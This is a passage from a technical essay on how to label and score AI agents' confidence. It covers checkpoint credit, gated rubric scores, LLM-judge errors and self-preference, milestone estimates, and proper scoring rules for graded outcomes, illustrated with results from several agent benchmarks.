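A log may not show whether the final product works. Annotators who had only the logs gave passing runs an average of 8.86 out of 10 and failing runs 7.88. In one failed spreadsheet run, the log supported all nine checklist items, so the credit from the log alone was 1, but the saved file failed the official tests. Adding the official result as a tenth item lowers the credit to 0.9, which is still a very high label for a failed file.

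The method was even weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The model abstained on 42% of the items, and in 58 of 74 pairs the solved and unsolved runs received the same credit.

### What 90% confidence means

When the label is checkpoint credit, the confidence with the lowest expected squared error is the expected credit. With unequal checkpoints, the average behind it is weighted by points:

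expected credit = Σ wₖpₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the number of points for checkpoint k, and pₖ is the chance of completing it. The formula holds no matter how the checkpoints depend on one another. If a task has four equal checkpoints and the agent has a 90% chance of completing each, expected credit is 0.9.

The chance of completing all four is 0.66 if the checkpoints are independent and 0.9 if they always succeed or fail together. It is lowest when no run ever misses more than one checkpoint. The four 10% failure rates then add up to 40% of runs, so the chance of full success is 0.6. In general, it lies between two limits:

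1 − Σ (1 − pₖ) ≤ chance of full success ≤ smallest pₖ

If the lower limit is negative, zero replaces it. An agent that reports 90% is well calibrated for credit in all three cases, but under strict success it could be overconfident by up to 30 percentage points. With Xu and colleagues' label, the best confidence to report is halfway between expected credit and the chance of full success, which is 78% if the four checkpoints are independent and between 75% and 90% otherwise.

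The limits on the chance of full success move further apart as the number of checkpoints grows. With 27 equally weighted checkpoints, each with a 90% chance of completion, expected credit is still 0.9, but the chance of full success can be anything from 0% to 90%. If the checkpoints are independent, that chance is 6%.

Results from *OSWorld 2.0* suggest that it is a bad idea to treat the checkpoints in real tasks as independent. Its best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the credit on average and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. If a task had 27 checkpoints and the agent had an independent 54.8% chance of completing each one, it would complete them all in fewer than one run in ten million. Completed checkpoints must therefore be heavily concentrated in some runs, probably partly because tasks differ in difficulty and partly because an early mistake can spoil several later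 parts.

Agents with almost the same average credit can also differ considerably in full success. When both could take several actions at once, GPT-5.5 averaged 49.5% credit and fully completed 13.0% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 48.9% and fully completed 18.2%. An estimator that forecast credit perfectly would give GPT-5.5 the higher average confidence, even though it finished fewer tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Its largest model averaged 53.3% credit, slightly less than Opus 4.8, but fully completed 21.2% of the tasks, slightly more than Opus 4.8.

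### Multiplying milestones to estimate full success

A product of checkpoint probabilities can be correct without independence if each probability is conditional on the earlier checkpoints. Phuong and colleagues used this fact in 2024 to estimate success rates on tasks that an agent almost never completes, as part of their tests for dangerous capabilities. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, present this milestone method in simplified form:

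P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Mₖ means that the agent has completed milestone k. A tester measures each factor separately by starting the agent with the earlier milestones already complete. Suppose a task has three milestones, and the agent has a 10% chance of completing each one after the ones before it. It completes the whole task once in 1,000 attempts on average, so 100 full runs would probably produce no successes. But 100 trials of each milestone would produce about ten successes each, enough for a rough estimate. Højmark and colleagues prove that the milestone estimate has no more variance than one from full runs with the same number of samples.

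The method assumes that an agent can succeed only by completing every milestone in the prescribed order. Højmark and colleagues tested it on ten tasks that fit this assumption because each step relied on the previous step's result. Their agents, built on the now obsolete GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. They started later milestones from the agent's own successful attempts at the earlier ones, rather than from a human-written solution as Phuong and colleagues had done. This should better reflect the position the agent would really be in.

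The accuracy of the estimates depended on what counted as success. When the agent had to submit every intermediate answer correctly and in order during a full run, the measured success rate was inside the estimate's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the estimates were consistently too low, and the measured rate was outside the interval for seven of the ten.

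The multiplication correctly gives the probability of succeeding by one particular route, but it underestimates the agents' overall chance of success because they could reach the right answer by other routes. The error is probably larger for less sequential work, such as repairing a large program with several faults that an agent can fix in any order. In a test for dangerous capabilities, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. An estimator that multiplies its confidence in successive checkpoints will also underestimate the chance of success if the label records only the final result.

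### Cases in which credit misleads

Easy early checkpoints inflate credit. In the egg task, opening the fridge already earns 0.25. An agent that is certain to open the fridge and do nothing more should report 25% confidence, because that is the credit it will get. A user who read this as a one-in-four chance of finding a clean egg in the microwave would be badly wrong. A checkpoint that almost every run passes raises nearly all the labels without helping to distinguish good runs from bad ones. Giving such a checkpoint few points reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

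An agent may also reach the goal by a route that skips a checkpoint. Suppose the office assistant orders lunch through a caterer whose website automatically files the expense request. A grader that checks whether the agent opened the expense form would withhold a quarter of the credit, while one that checks for the request itself would award it. Xu and colleagues address some of these cases by giving a run full credit if the final product is correct but a grader has misjudged an intermediate step.

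Some tasks, however, require the agent to reach the result in a particular way. When Ma and colleagues ask an agent to look something up in a database, they accept a correct answer only if the agent consulted the database, because a lucky guess could otherwise earn full credit.

An agent may also undo work it has completed. Suppose the assistant books the room, then accidentally cancels it while correcting the invitations. A grader that checks the final state, as in *OSWorld 2.0*, gives no credit for the booking. *AgentBoard*'s progress rate would not fall, because it records the highest value reached during the run. An agent that notices the cancellation should lower its confidence if the label describes the final state, but not if it describes the furthest progress. The highest value is useful for studying how far an agent can get, but it is the wrong label for a user who needs a meeting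 room.

In other tasks, nearly all the value depends on the last step. An agent that copies and builds the JanusGraph code but never starts the server earns 4 of 6 points, although the user asked for a running database and has nothing to connect to. The label is 0.67 as a plain share of points and 0.33 under Xu and colleagues' formula. Prerequisites like those in *WebArena-Pro* would not lower this score, because they remove credit from later parts when an earlier part fails, and here the last part fails. A gate, which sets the whole score to zero if one criterion fails, would remove the credit, but that might be too harsh if the user can start the server with a single command.

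In some tasks, the agent should stop before the last step. In one of the tests by Li, Cao and colleagues, a simulated older user wanted to hire a freelancer and asked to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the simulated user rated the result 5 out of 5, but the checker recorded a failure because the original task required a sent offer. In their study, stops that the user had requested accounted for 11.2% of the cases that lost points. An agent that was rightly confident it had followed the user's instructions would look overconfident in these cases. Dividing the original task into finer checkpoints would not fix this, because the user had changed what the task required.

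## Rubric scores and the graders behind them

A checkpoint records whether the agent completed a part of the task. A rubric can also cover how well the agent did it and what the agent should have left alone. For the office assistant, "the attendees received an invitation" would work as a checkpoint. "The invitation explains clearly what the meeting is about" and "nothing else in the calendar changed" are more typical of a rubric. A program can compare two versions of a calendar, but deciding whether an explanation is clear takes judgment. Benchmark designers now usually leave that to a language model, which they call the judge.

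A rubric score therefore depends on the rule that combines the criteria and on the judge's verdicts. A change in either can give the same run a different label.

### Rules for combining criteria

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

score = Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ

Here cₖ is the verdict on criterion k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is its weight. The arithmetic is the same as for weighted checkpoints, so the best confidence is again the expected score. With a plain average, passing minor criteria can make up for failing an essential one, so an assistant that sends a clear, polite, well-formatted invitation to the wrong people could still score well.

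A gate prevents this by multiplying the average by g, which is 1 if the run meets a mandatory requirement and 0 if it does not:

score = g × Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, use this rule for agents that delegate subtasks to copies of themselves. They set g to 0 if a copy doesn't finish its subtask, for example because it ran out of steps, so an unfinished run scores 0 even if it met most of the criteria.

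In other benchmarks, safety is the gate. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, multiply the rest of the score by 0 if the agent took a forbidden action. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, use the same form for 320 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and law:

task score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Safety is 0 after a severe violation, such as deleting data without authorization, and 1 otherwise. Robustness measures how well the agent recovered from tool errors. *Claw-Eval* counts a run with no injected errors as fully robust. With that convention and *ClawTrack*'s weights, every safe run without injected errors scores at least 0.2. Among the ten invented runs, run 10, which finished nothing, would score 0.2, and run 6, which missed only lunch, would score 0.8. The average label would rise from 0.65 to 0.72, so estimator A, whose average confidence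 exactly matched the average credit, would look underconfident by 7 percentage points. If the agent in run 4 had also deleted a colleague's files, that run's label would fall from 0.8 to 0.

Wu and colleagues count a run as a pass if its task score is at least 0.75 and a separate score for the agent's working process is at least 0.60. A safe, error-free run reaches 0.75 with a completion score of only 0.69, so an incomplete run can pass. One run failed despite a perfect task score because the agent had searched aimlessly for several turns, which lowered its process score to 0.38. If the agent had been 95% confident in that result, it would have been right, but scoring its confidence against the fail label would have counted it as wrong.

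Small changes to the pass line seem to have little effect on how models rank. When Ye and colleagues moved theirs between 0.70 and 0.80, the rankings stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89. Calibration is more sensitive to the pass line because it depends on how many runs pass, not just on which model passes most often.

With a gate, the confidence with the lowest expected squared error is

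expected score = chance of passing the gate × expected score of runs that pass it

If breaking the rules scores 0, an agent with an 80% chance of following them, and an expected score of 0.9 when it does, should state 72%. None of its runs might score close to that, since a fifth of them score 0 and the others score around 0.9.

### One slide, two labels

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web searches, arranges its criteria in a tree. The leaves are yes-or-no checks, 34 per task on average, and each node above them combines the scores of its children. If any child marked critical scores below 1, the parent scores 0. Otherwise the parent's score is the average of its non-critical children, or 1 if it has none. In a search for five pieces of furniture within a budget, the budget is critical and the individual pieces are not. An answer with four suitable pieces within the budget scores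 0.8, and one with five suitable pieces that cost too much scores 0.

Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, found that this rule often failed to reward partial progress on their 120 PowerPoint tasks. They replaced it with

score = max(0, average of critical children − 0.3 × (1 − average of non-critical children))

If all the children are critical, or none are, the score is their plain average.

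In one task, the agent must add a text box to a slide about earthworms. The box must explain the word "prostomium" and be placed above that word on a diagram. In a test attempt, the explanation was correct, but the box was near the bottom of the slide, so the attempt failed a critical criterion. It scored 0.67, which is what the rule gives if the attempt met two of three critical criteria (box, explanation and position) and lost nothing elsewhere. Under the *Mind2Web 2* rule, the wrong position would make the score 0.

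The table shows the results of applying both rules to this attempt and three invented variations, assuming those three critical criteria and one non-critical criterion, and no other changes to the presentation.

| Attempt | *Mind2Web 2* rule | *PPT-EVAL* rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1 | 1 |
| Box in the wrong place | 0 | .67 |
| Box in the wrong place, another slide changed | 0 | .37 |
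| Box correct, another slide changed | 0 | .70 |

An estimator that gave the misplaced box a confidence of 0.7 would have a squared error of 0.001 under the *PPT-EVAL* rule and 0.49 under the other rule. Partial credit seems fairer here, since a user can drag a text box to the right place in seconds. Whether a correct box with damage to another slide deserves almost the same score is less clear, because it depends on what changed on that slide and whether the user would notice.

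### When the judge is wrong

Another *PPT-EVAL* task was to put a suitable emoji next to each social class named on a slide. The human evaluator considered one attempt perfect. The judge gave it 0.5 because it misidentified a farmer emoji as a king, called that inappropriate for a "classless society", and also criticized the emojis' positions. An agent that was 90% confident would have a squared error of 0.01 against the human's verdict and 0.16 against the judge's.

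The judge's mistakes are part of the label, so an estimator that minimizes its squared error learns to forecast the score that this judge will give, which may differ from the quality of the slide. Gandhi and colleagues asked people to create attempts with different amounts of progress, then checked whether the rubric scores fell in the expected range. The scores fell in that range for all of the attempts with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones, but for only 44% of those with "some progress" and 62% of those with "significant progress".

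Five agent benchmarks compared the judge's verdicts with people's on each criterion. *ShellBench* (2026) covers everyday tasks, *iPrefBench* (2026) and *iOSWorld* (2026) cover phone use, and *HealthAdminBench* (2026) covers healthcare administration. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) examines the values that agents' behavior reflects.

| Benchmark | Agreement | Pattern in the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| *ShellBench* | 89.9% | People confirmed 81 of 84 safety passes but only 10 of 17 safety failures |
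| *iPrefBench* | 95.7% | Agreement on whole tasks was slightly higher, at 97.0% |
| *iOSWorld* | 86% | No errors on taps and swipes, 13–16% on criteria about meaning and reports |
| *HealthAdminBench* | 93.3% | Human reviewers agreed with each other equally often |
| *Agent-ValueBench* | 91.8% | The most common error was full marks where people gave half |

These figures are fairly good, and disagreement does not always mean the judge is wrong. *PRBench* (2025) compared verdicts on language models' answers to professional questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.589 between two experts, and about 0.60 between the better judges and the experts.

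Judges err in both directions. The judge in *Agent-ValueBench* was sometimes lenient about half-met criteria, while the judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) were stricter than experts, probably because they interpreted partial fulfilment differently. One remedy is to allow only "met" and "not met". For research agents, *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that this raised agreement between people and judges by about 20 percentage points compared with a three-level scale. Some of that gain is automatic, because graders have fewer ways to disagree when there are only two options.

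A grading error does the most damage at a gate. Under a safety multiplier, each of the seven unconfirmed safety failures in *ShellBench* would have wrongly set a whole run's score to 0. Ye and colleagues reduce this risk by writing 125 rules for forbidden actions and having a program check them against the agent's tool calls and the service logs. When they used a language model for this check, it missed 12 of 27 violations, even though it had the full transcript and the grading code. A deterministic check is the better choice for a gate wherever someone can write one.

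The same judge can also give the same run different scores. Gandhi and colleagues graded a fixed set of runs five times on the 61 tasks whose rubrics can give varying results. The mean variance was 0.0062 for one agent's runs (a standard deviation of about 0.08) and much smaller for another's. Replacing the judge with a different model changed scores by 0.1 on average. Even small variation can change whether a run counts as a strict success, so *FrontierChallenge* set its pass line slightly below full marks.

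### Judges that favor their own family

A judge may also be too generous to outputs from its own model or related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with criteria that a program could verify. They calculated how often the judge marked criteria as met when the output had failed them, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

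On programming problems, most judges had a ratio above 1. GPT-5, since superseded, had a ratio of 20, but 97% of its verdicts were right, so the bias can have affected only a small share of them. On simple writing instructions, only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically clear bias, and a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

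Other evidence is mixed on whether judges favor answers from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges with a five-part rubric ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such preference in two model families, and each graded the other's answers very slightly more leniently.

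All of these studies graded answers or short programs. Ye and colleagues examined agents' runs, using a Claude model as both judge and simulated user in their conversation tasks, then replacing it with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 led by 2.6 points with the Claude model in those roles, by 2.6 with GPT-5.4 and by 5.3 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is reassuring that the lead did not shrink with models from other families, although the test included only three agents.

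Self-preference would be a particular problem in a study of confidence. The same flaws in a model may make an agent overconfident in its report and lead a judge built on that model to score the report too highly. The agent would then look better calibrated than it is. Agreement among several model judges would not rule out this shared error. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), agreement between models and people on two subjective rubrics was only 58% and 66% of the agreement among people, compared with 88% on a rubric for task quality.

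### Four agents and two judges in a simulated bank

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) reports enough detail to show how gates and judges interact. The agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In a single-turn setting, they worked on 25 banking tasks without further instructions from the user. In a multi-turn setting, they worked on 25 other tasks with a simulated manager who supplied information, approved payments and changed instructions. Each model attempted every task eight times, for 200 attempts per model in each setting and 1,600 in total.

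The single-turn reward is the weighted share of criteria that the attempt met. The multi-turn reward is the average of that share and the share of programmed checks that the attempt passed. In both settings, failing a mandatory requirement sets the reward to 0. One task was to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. In one attempt, Grok paid every partner correctly and received a reward of 1. In another, it also paid out exactly $40,000, but it left an unpaid $275 receivable out of the calculation, gave one partner $165 too much, and received a reward of 0.

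Sol was the main judge, and Opus graded the same attempts for comparison. The full passes in the table come from the main grading.

| Setting | Model | Mean reward, Sol judging | Mean reward, Opus judging | Full passes out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | Gemini | .513 | .518 | 77 |
| Single-turn | Opus | .438 | .439 | 84 |
| Single-turn | Grok | .390 | .388 | 68 |
| Single-turn | Sol | .638 | .645 | 110 |
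| Multi-turn | Gemini | .510 | .571 | 73 |
| Multi-turn | Opus | .538 | .566 | 88 |
| Multi-turn | Grok | .426 | .422 | 73 |
| Multi-turn | Sol | .439 | .465 | 85 |

Gemini earned a higher mean reward than Opus on the single-turn tasks but had fewer full passes. Of the 1,600 attempts, 812 earned 0, 658 earned 1, and only 130 earned something in between. The table's figures imply that those 130 averaged about 0.93, so nearly all of the partial credit went to near misses. A mean reward of 0.5 in *Bank-World* therefore mostly reflects a mix of 1s and 0s.

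Opus had the highest mean reward on the multi-turn tasks when Sol judged, but Gemini led by 0.005 when Opus judged. Opus had the most full passes under both judges. The two judges agreed on 96.4% of the multi-turn criteria and on full success in 98.6% of attempts, but one verdict on a mandatory criterion can change a reward from 0 to 0.9.

The change of leader is weak evidence about which model is better, because the 95% interval for Gemini's mean under Sol runs from 0.387 to 0.631 and the multi-turn differences between models were inconclusive. The size of the shift matters more for calibration. Gemini's mean label rose by 0.061 when the judge changed, so any estimator's mean gap on those 200 attempts would fall by 6.1 percentage points.

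The shift does not look like self-preference. Opus scored Gemini's attempts 0.061 higher than Sol did, but its own only 0.028 higher and Sol's 0.026 higher. Rupawalla cautions that the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Long records may also have caused errors, because the judges received shortened versions of 780 of the 800 multi-turn attempts. The audits did not measure whether the missing text would have changed a verdict.

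Opus also graded 64 attempts twice from identical requests. The second grading changed 7 of 353 verdicts, which altered the rewards of two attempts. Two attempts also changed between a full pass and a failure.

### What a score of 0.7 means

A rubric score of 0.7 is the value the scoring rule returned for a finished run, not a 70% chance that the run succeeded. Under the *PPT-EVAL* rule, 0.7 can mean a flawless edit with an unwanted change elsewhere. With *ClawTrack*'s weights, it can mean a completion score of 0.625 in a safe run without tool errors. Partial credit can also reflect the grader's doubt. One *PPT-EVAL* check returns 0.5 when the judge cannot tell from the screenshots whether the agent highlighted the right text.

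Rubric scores also aren't comparable across tasks. *Bank-World* uses one general formula for its multi-turn tasks, but the criteria, weights and gates differ from task to task. Gemini averaged 0.922 on a task about seasonal funding without a full pass in eight attempts, yet it averaged 0.875 on a task about late charges and fully passed seven times. An estimator that answered 0.9 for both tasks would be close to the mean reward on each, but a bank that needed finished work would have got it only on the late-charges task.

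This is a problem for calibration curves, which plot the average label at each level of confidence and usually pool all the tasks. Suppose an estimator answers 0.7 for every run of two tasks. The runs of one task average 0.9 under a lenient rubric, and the runs of the other average 0.5 under a strict one. If both tasks have the same number of runs, the pooled average is 0.7 and the estimator looks perfectly calibrated. Errors can also cancel with strict success, but the pooled figure then still means that 70% of the runs met all their requirements. An average of rubric scores has a clear meaning only if a point on one rubric is worth as much as a point on the other.

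Whoever pools scores from different tasks should justify the assumption that they are comparable. One test would be to show people runs from different tasks with the same score and ask whether they find them equally useful. Without such evidence, it is safer to plot a separate curve for each task, or for each group of tasks with closely matched rubrics. Lyu and colleagues avoid the assumption when they train their agents to write rubrics, because they reward a rubric for ranking verified successes above failures on the same subtask.

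A label can also have a margin of error. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a judge's ratings with people's on one half of a dataset and used the errors to put intervals around its ratings on the other half. For the relevance of summaries, one method's intervals contained the human rating 91% of the time, but they were 2.1 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge was the old GPT-4o mini, and a current model would probably allow narrower intervals. When the margin is that wide, a small difference between an agent's confidence and its rubric score is very weak evidence about the agent.

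A brief search found no study that scored an agent's confidence against a rubric score. *RubricRefine* (2026) instead uses the share of rubric points as the confidence and a binary check of the result as the label. *Last Step Matters* (2026) is closer to the usual practice. At the end of long tasks, its agents stated an average confidence of 65.0%, but 30.8% of the runs succeeded. The ECE was 34.2 percentage points, the same as the mean gap, so the agents were overconfident in nearly every bin. It is unknown how much of that gap would remain if the failed runs received rubric scores.

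## Graded outcomes and the forecasts that match them

A task with checkpoints or a rubric has a finished state, even if few runs reach it, but much engineering work has none. An agent that speeds up a database can nearly always make it a little faster, and one that designs a concrete building can often find a slightly cheaper frame. The outcome is graded, and no particular value means the job is done.

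A researcher can still set a pass line, but the resulting pass/fail label may carry very little information. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models a set of engineering problems, including the design of an electric aircraft. Only one of the 112 aircraft designs got full marks. If full marks were the pass line, an estimator that always answered 0% would have a Brier score of 0.009, even though it could not distinguish good designs from bad ones.

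### One average, two kinds of run

A graded label keeps those differences, but a single confidence number doesn't show how likely each grade is. Suppose an agent rewrites the core of a database, with a 70% chance that the new version is correct and earns full credit, and a 30% chance that it earns nothing. In another run, the agent makes a safe change that is certain to earn 0.7. Expected credit is 0.7 in both runs, but only the rewrite could earn full credit. If the agent reports 70% each time, it is right about the expected credit, but its user can't tell from that number which run was the gamble and which was the modest improvement.

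The squared error treats the two runs differently. Let Y be the credit, μ its expected value and c the confidence. Then

E[(c − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (c − μ)²

This follows from writing c − Y as (c − μ) + (μ − Y) and squaring it. The cross term, 2(c − μ)(μ − Y), averages to zero because the mean of Y is μ. The other two terms average to the variance of the outcome plus the squared difference between c and μ. With labels of 0 and 1, the variance is q(1 − q), which gives the earlier formula for the Brier score.

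No forecast can reduce the variance in a run's outcome. The best forecast, 0.7, therefore has an expected squared error of 0.21 for the all-or-nothing run and 0 for the steady run. A low average squared error may mean only that the runs were easy to predict.

Expected credit also has a simple relation to pass lines. A run that earns 0.7 passes every line up to 0.7 and none above it, so it passes 70% of all possible lines between 0 and 1. The same holds for any other credit. Averaging over the possible results of a run gives

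expected credit = ∫₀¹ P(Y ≥ L) dL

where L is the pass line. In the ten invented office runs, nine pass any line up to 0.25, eight pass lines between 0.25 and 0.5, six pass lines between 0.5 and 0.75, and three pass the lines above that. The average of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 is 0.65, which is the mean credit.

So expected credit is the chance of success for someone who picks the pass line at random, which hardly anyone does. A user who needs a credit of at least 0.9 should prefer the all-or-nothing run, and one who needs only 0.6 should prefer the steady run, but both users see an expected credit of 70% for either run.

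### Four questions and their scores

The alternative is to ask the agent for something more specific, or for more than one number. Each question needs a score that forecasters maximize on average by stating what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a score proper, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. Most recent work reverses the sign, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The table does too, so lower scores there are better.

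| Question | Score | Best answer, all-or-nothing run | Best answer, steady run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected credit | Squared error | .7 | .7 |
| Median credit | Pinball loss at 50% | 1 | .7 |
| 80% interval | Interval score | 0 to 1 | .7 to .7 |
| Whole distribution | Continuous ranked probability score | 30% at 0, 70% at 1 | 100% at .7 |

The median is one example of a quantile, a value that the result has a given chance τ of falling below. The matching score is the pinball loss. For a forecast x and a result y, it is

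loss = τ(y − x) if y ≥ x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if y < x

A user who wants a dependable minimum can ask for the 10% quantile. The pinball loss for this forecast is a penalty of 0.9 per unit when the result is below the forecast and 0.1 per unit when it is above. Raising the forecast slightly increases the penalty by 0.9 per unit if the result is lower and reduces it by 0.1 per unit if the result is higher. These effects balance when the result is lower 10% of the time, so the agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its honest 10% quantile. For the 50% quantile, the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

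An 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. For an interval from l to u with stated coverage 1 − α, the interval score is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the result to the interval, or 0 if it is inside)

For 80% coverage, 2/α is 10. Suppose an agent gives an interval of 0.5 to 0.8 and the run's result is 0.4. The interval is 0.3 wide and the result is 0.1 below it, so the score is 0.3 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.3. A wider interval of 0.35 to 0.85 would have scored 0.5. If the result had been 0.6, the narrow interval would have scored 0.3 and the wide one still 0.5.

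A model could achieve perfect coverage with infinitely wide intervals, as Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *QuantSightBench*, so the simpler method of counting how often the intervals contain the result is not enough. They asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about world events, such as the size of the 2025 silver deficit. The best model's intervals contained the answer 79.1% of the time. All 11 models gave intervals that were too narrow, though these were older models, and they were forecasting the news rather than their own work.

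The most informative answer is a whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares it with the result:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the forecast chance that the credit is at most x, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if the result y is at most x and 0 otherwise. For credit between 0 and 1, this score equals the Brier score averaged over every pass line. The agent's forecast implies a chance of passing at each line, which is compared with whether the run passed.

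The CRPS can therefore catch errors that the squared error misses. Suppose an agent expects an all-or-nothing run but gets the steady one. Its mean forecast of 0.7 is exactly right, so its squared error is 0, but its CRPS is 0.21. The agent gave a 70% chance of passing at every line, while the steady run was sure to pass below 0.7 and sure to fail above it. The forecast was therefore off by 0.3 below 0.7 and by 0.7 above it, which gives a CRPS of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7².

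A user with a full distribution can also choose the passing score later and read off the chance of reaching it. But a full distribution is harder to get from a language model than the two endpoints of an interval, which is why Qin and Andriushchenko chose intervals.

### Naming the quantity in the question

The question put to the agent must name the quantity in the label. "What score will this run get?" doesn't name one, so for the all-or-nothing run an agent could reasonably answer 0.7 (the mean) or 1 (the median and the most likely score). Whichever it picks, some common scoring rule will penalize it.

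*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how serious this problem can be, using a simulation of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew how the price was generated forecast its true mean each day, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05 and an optimist always forecast 5. The average errors over 100,000 forecasts were as follows.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
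|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | .97 | .97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | .87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | .96 | 19.24 |

Relative error is the size of the miss divided by the forecast. The statistician won only on squared error, the one measure that rewards forecasting the mean. The pessimist narrowly won on absolute error because the price was usually low but occasionally made large jumps, so its median was far below its mean. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who forecast the median instead had an absolute error of 0.86, well below the pessimist's.

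Gneiting concludes that an evaluator should either tell forecasters in advance how they will be scored or ask for a specific quantity and use a score that fits it. When the forecaster is an agent, the request needs to specify more than "mean" or "median".

The question should also specify the unit, the test cases the grader will use, and the score for an invalid submission. An agent that forecasts its result on the examples it has seen will look overconfident if the label comes from harder ones.

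Some quantities have no matching score. One is the average credit in the worst tenth of possible results, which a cautious user might want to know and which finance calls conditional value-at-risk. Gneiting proves that no score for a single-number forecast rewards reporting this average honestly. The 10% quantile is a workable substitute, although it does not show how bad the results below it are.

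### Distributions and intervals for written answers

Researchers first tried these richer forecasts on long written answers. Because "70% confident" is ambiguous, Huang and colleagues collected a confidence for every level of correctness. In one method, a model rates its own answer several times on a scale such as 0 to 5, and the share of ratings at each level becomes its confidence in that level. In another, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the distribution is based on how similar those answers are. They also treat correctness as a distribution, because evaluators can disagree about an answer.

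Huang and colleagues compare the two distributions by calculating an ECE for each level of correctness and weighting it by how often that level occurs. This measure ignores the distance between levels. If an answer earns 4 out of 5, a forecast that puts all its weight on 3 counts as just as wrong as one that puts it all on 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the CRPS would be 0.2 for the first forecast and 0.8 for the second. Huang and colleagues recognize this problem and also report the correlation between expected confidence and expected correctness.

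The two measures can lead to very different conclusions. On news summaries, repeated self-rating had a weighted ECE of 15.2%, compared with 78.5% for a simpler baseline, averaged over five models that are now obsolete. But the correlation was only 0.19, so the forecasts were little help in telling which summaries were better.

Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, predicted continuous quality scores on 11 datasets, including summaries, translations and code, with a point estimate and a 95% interval for each output. Their better method fitted a small statistical model to convert signals, such as the agreement among several outputs, into the score. Its accuracy leveled off after about 16 scored examples.

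The best signal gave a typical error of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because some of the quality scores barely vary, and always predicting the mean would also give a small error for those.

The intervals were mostly too narrow. With the best signal, the 95% intervals contained about 79% of the scores. With confidence that the model stated in words, they contained only 6–16%, although Hsu and colleagues attribute much of this to the type of statistical model they chose. They also gave a language model a description of the quality score and up to 16 examples, then asked it directly for the estimate and interval, but it did worse than the fitted model. A forecaster needs to be told which quantity to predict, but may still have little sense of its scale.

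### From seconds and dollars to credit

Engineering results come in different units, so a benchmark designer has to convert them before averaging. Cole and colleagues start with a task reward r and calculate

credit = max(0, min(1, (r − b) / (c − b)))

Here b is the baseline, which is the reward of the starting solution, and c is a ceiling that represents attainable performance. A result at or below the baseline scores 0, and one at or above the ceiling scores 1.

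The choice of ceiling can affect the credit as much as the agent's work does. Suppose an agent makes a program run 40 seconds faster. The credit is 0.5 if the ceiling is a saving of 80 seconds, and 0.8 if it is 50 seconds. An agent that reported 80% confidence would look overconfident by 30 percentage points with the first ceiling and perfectly calibrated with the second.

*OWE-Bench* sets the ceilings of its 26 tasks in several ways. Six are exact, such as solving every chess puzzle, and six are estimated engineering bounds. Four add a margin to the best known result. For example, full marks for the concrete buildings require a design 0.37% cheaper than the best one known. Eight come from a model or reference solution, and the task authors chose the remaining two as targets. Some of these estimates are rough. The ceiling for a graphics program is 6.64 times fewer instructions, but the cost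 model behind it gave a range of 3.7 to 8.3. Cole and colleagues accept that some ceilings may be out of reach and that agents may exceed others.

The reward itself may also be curved. For several speed tasks it is

r = ln(1 / (1 − p)) / ln 20

where p is the share of the distance from the starting solution to the estimated bound. Going halfway earns 0.23, three quarters earns 0.46, and 95% earns 1. An agent that correctly judged that it had gone halfway and reported 50% would appear overconfident by 27 points.

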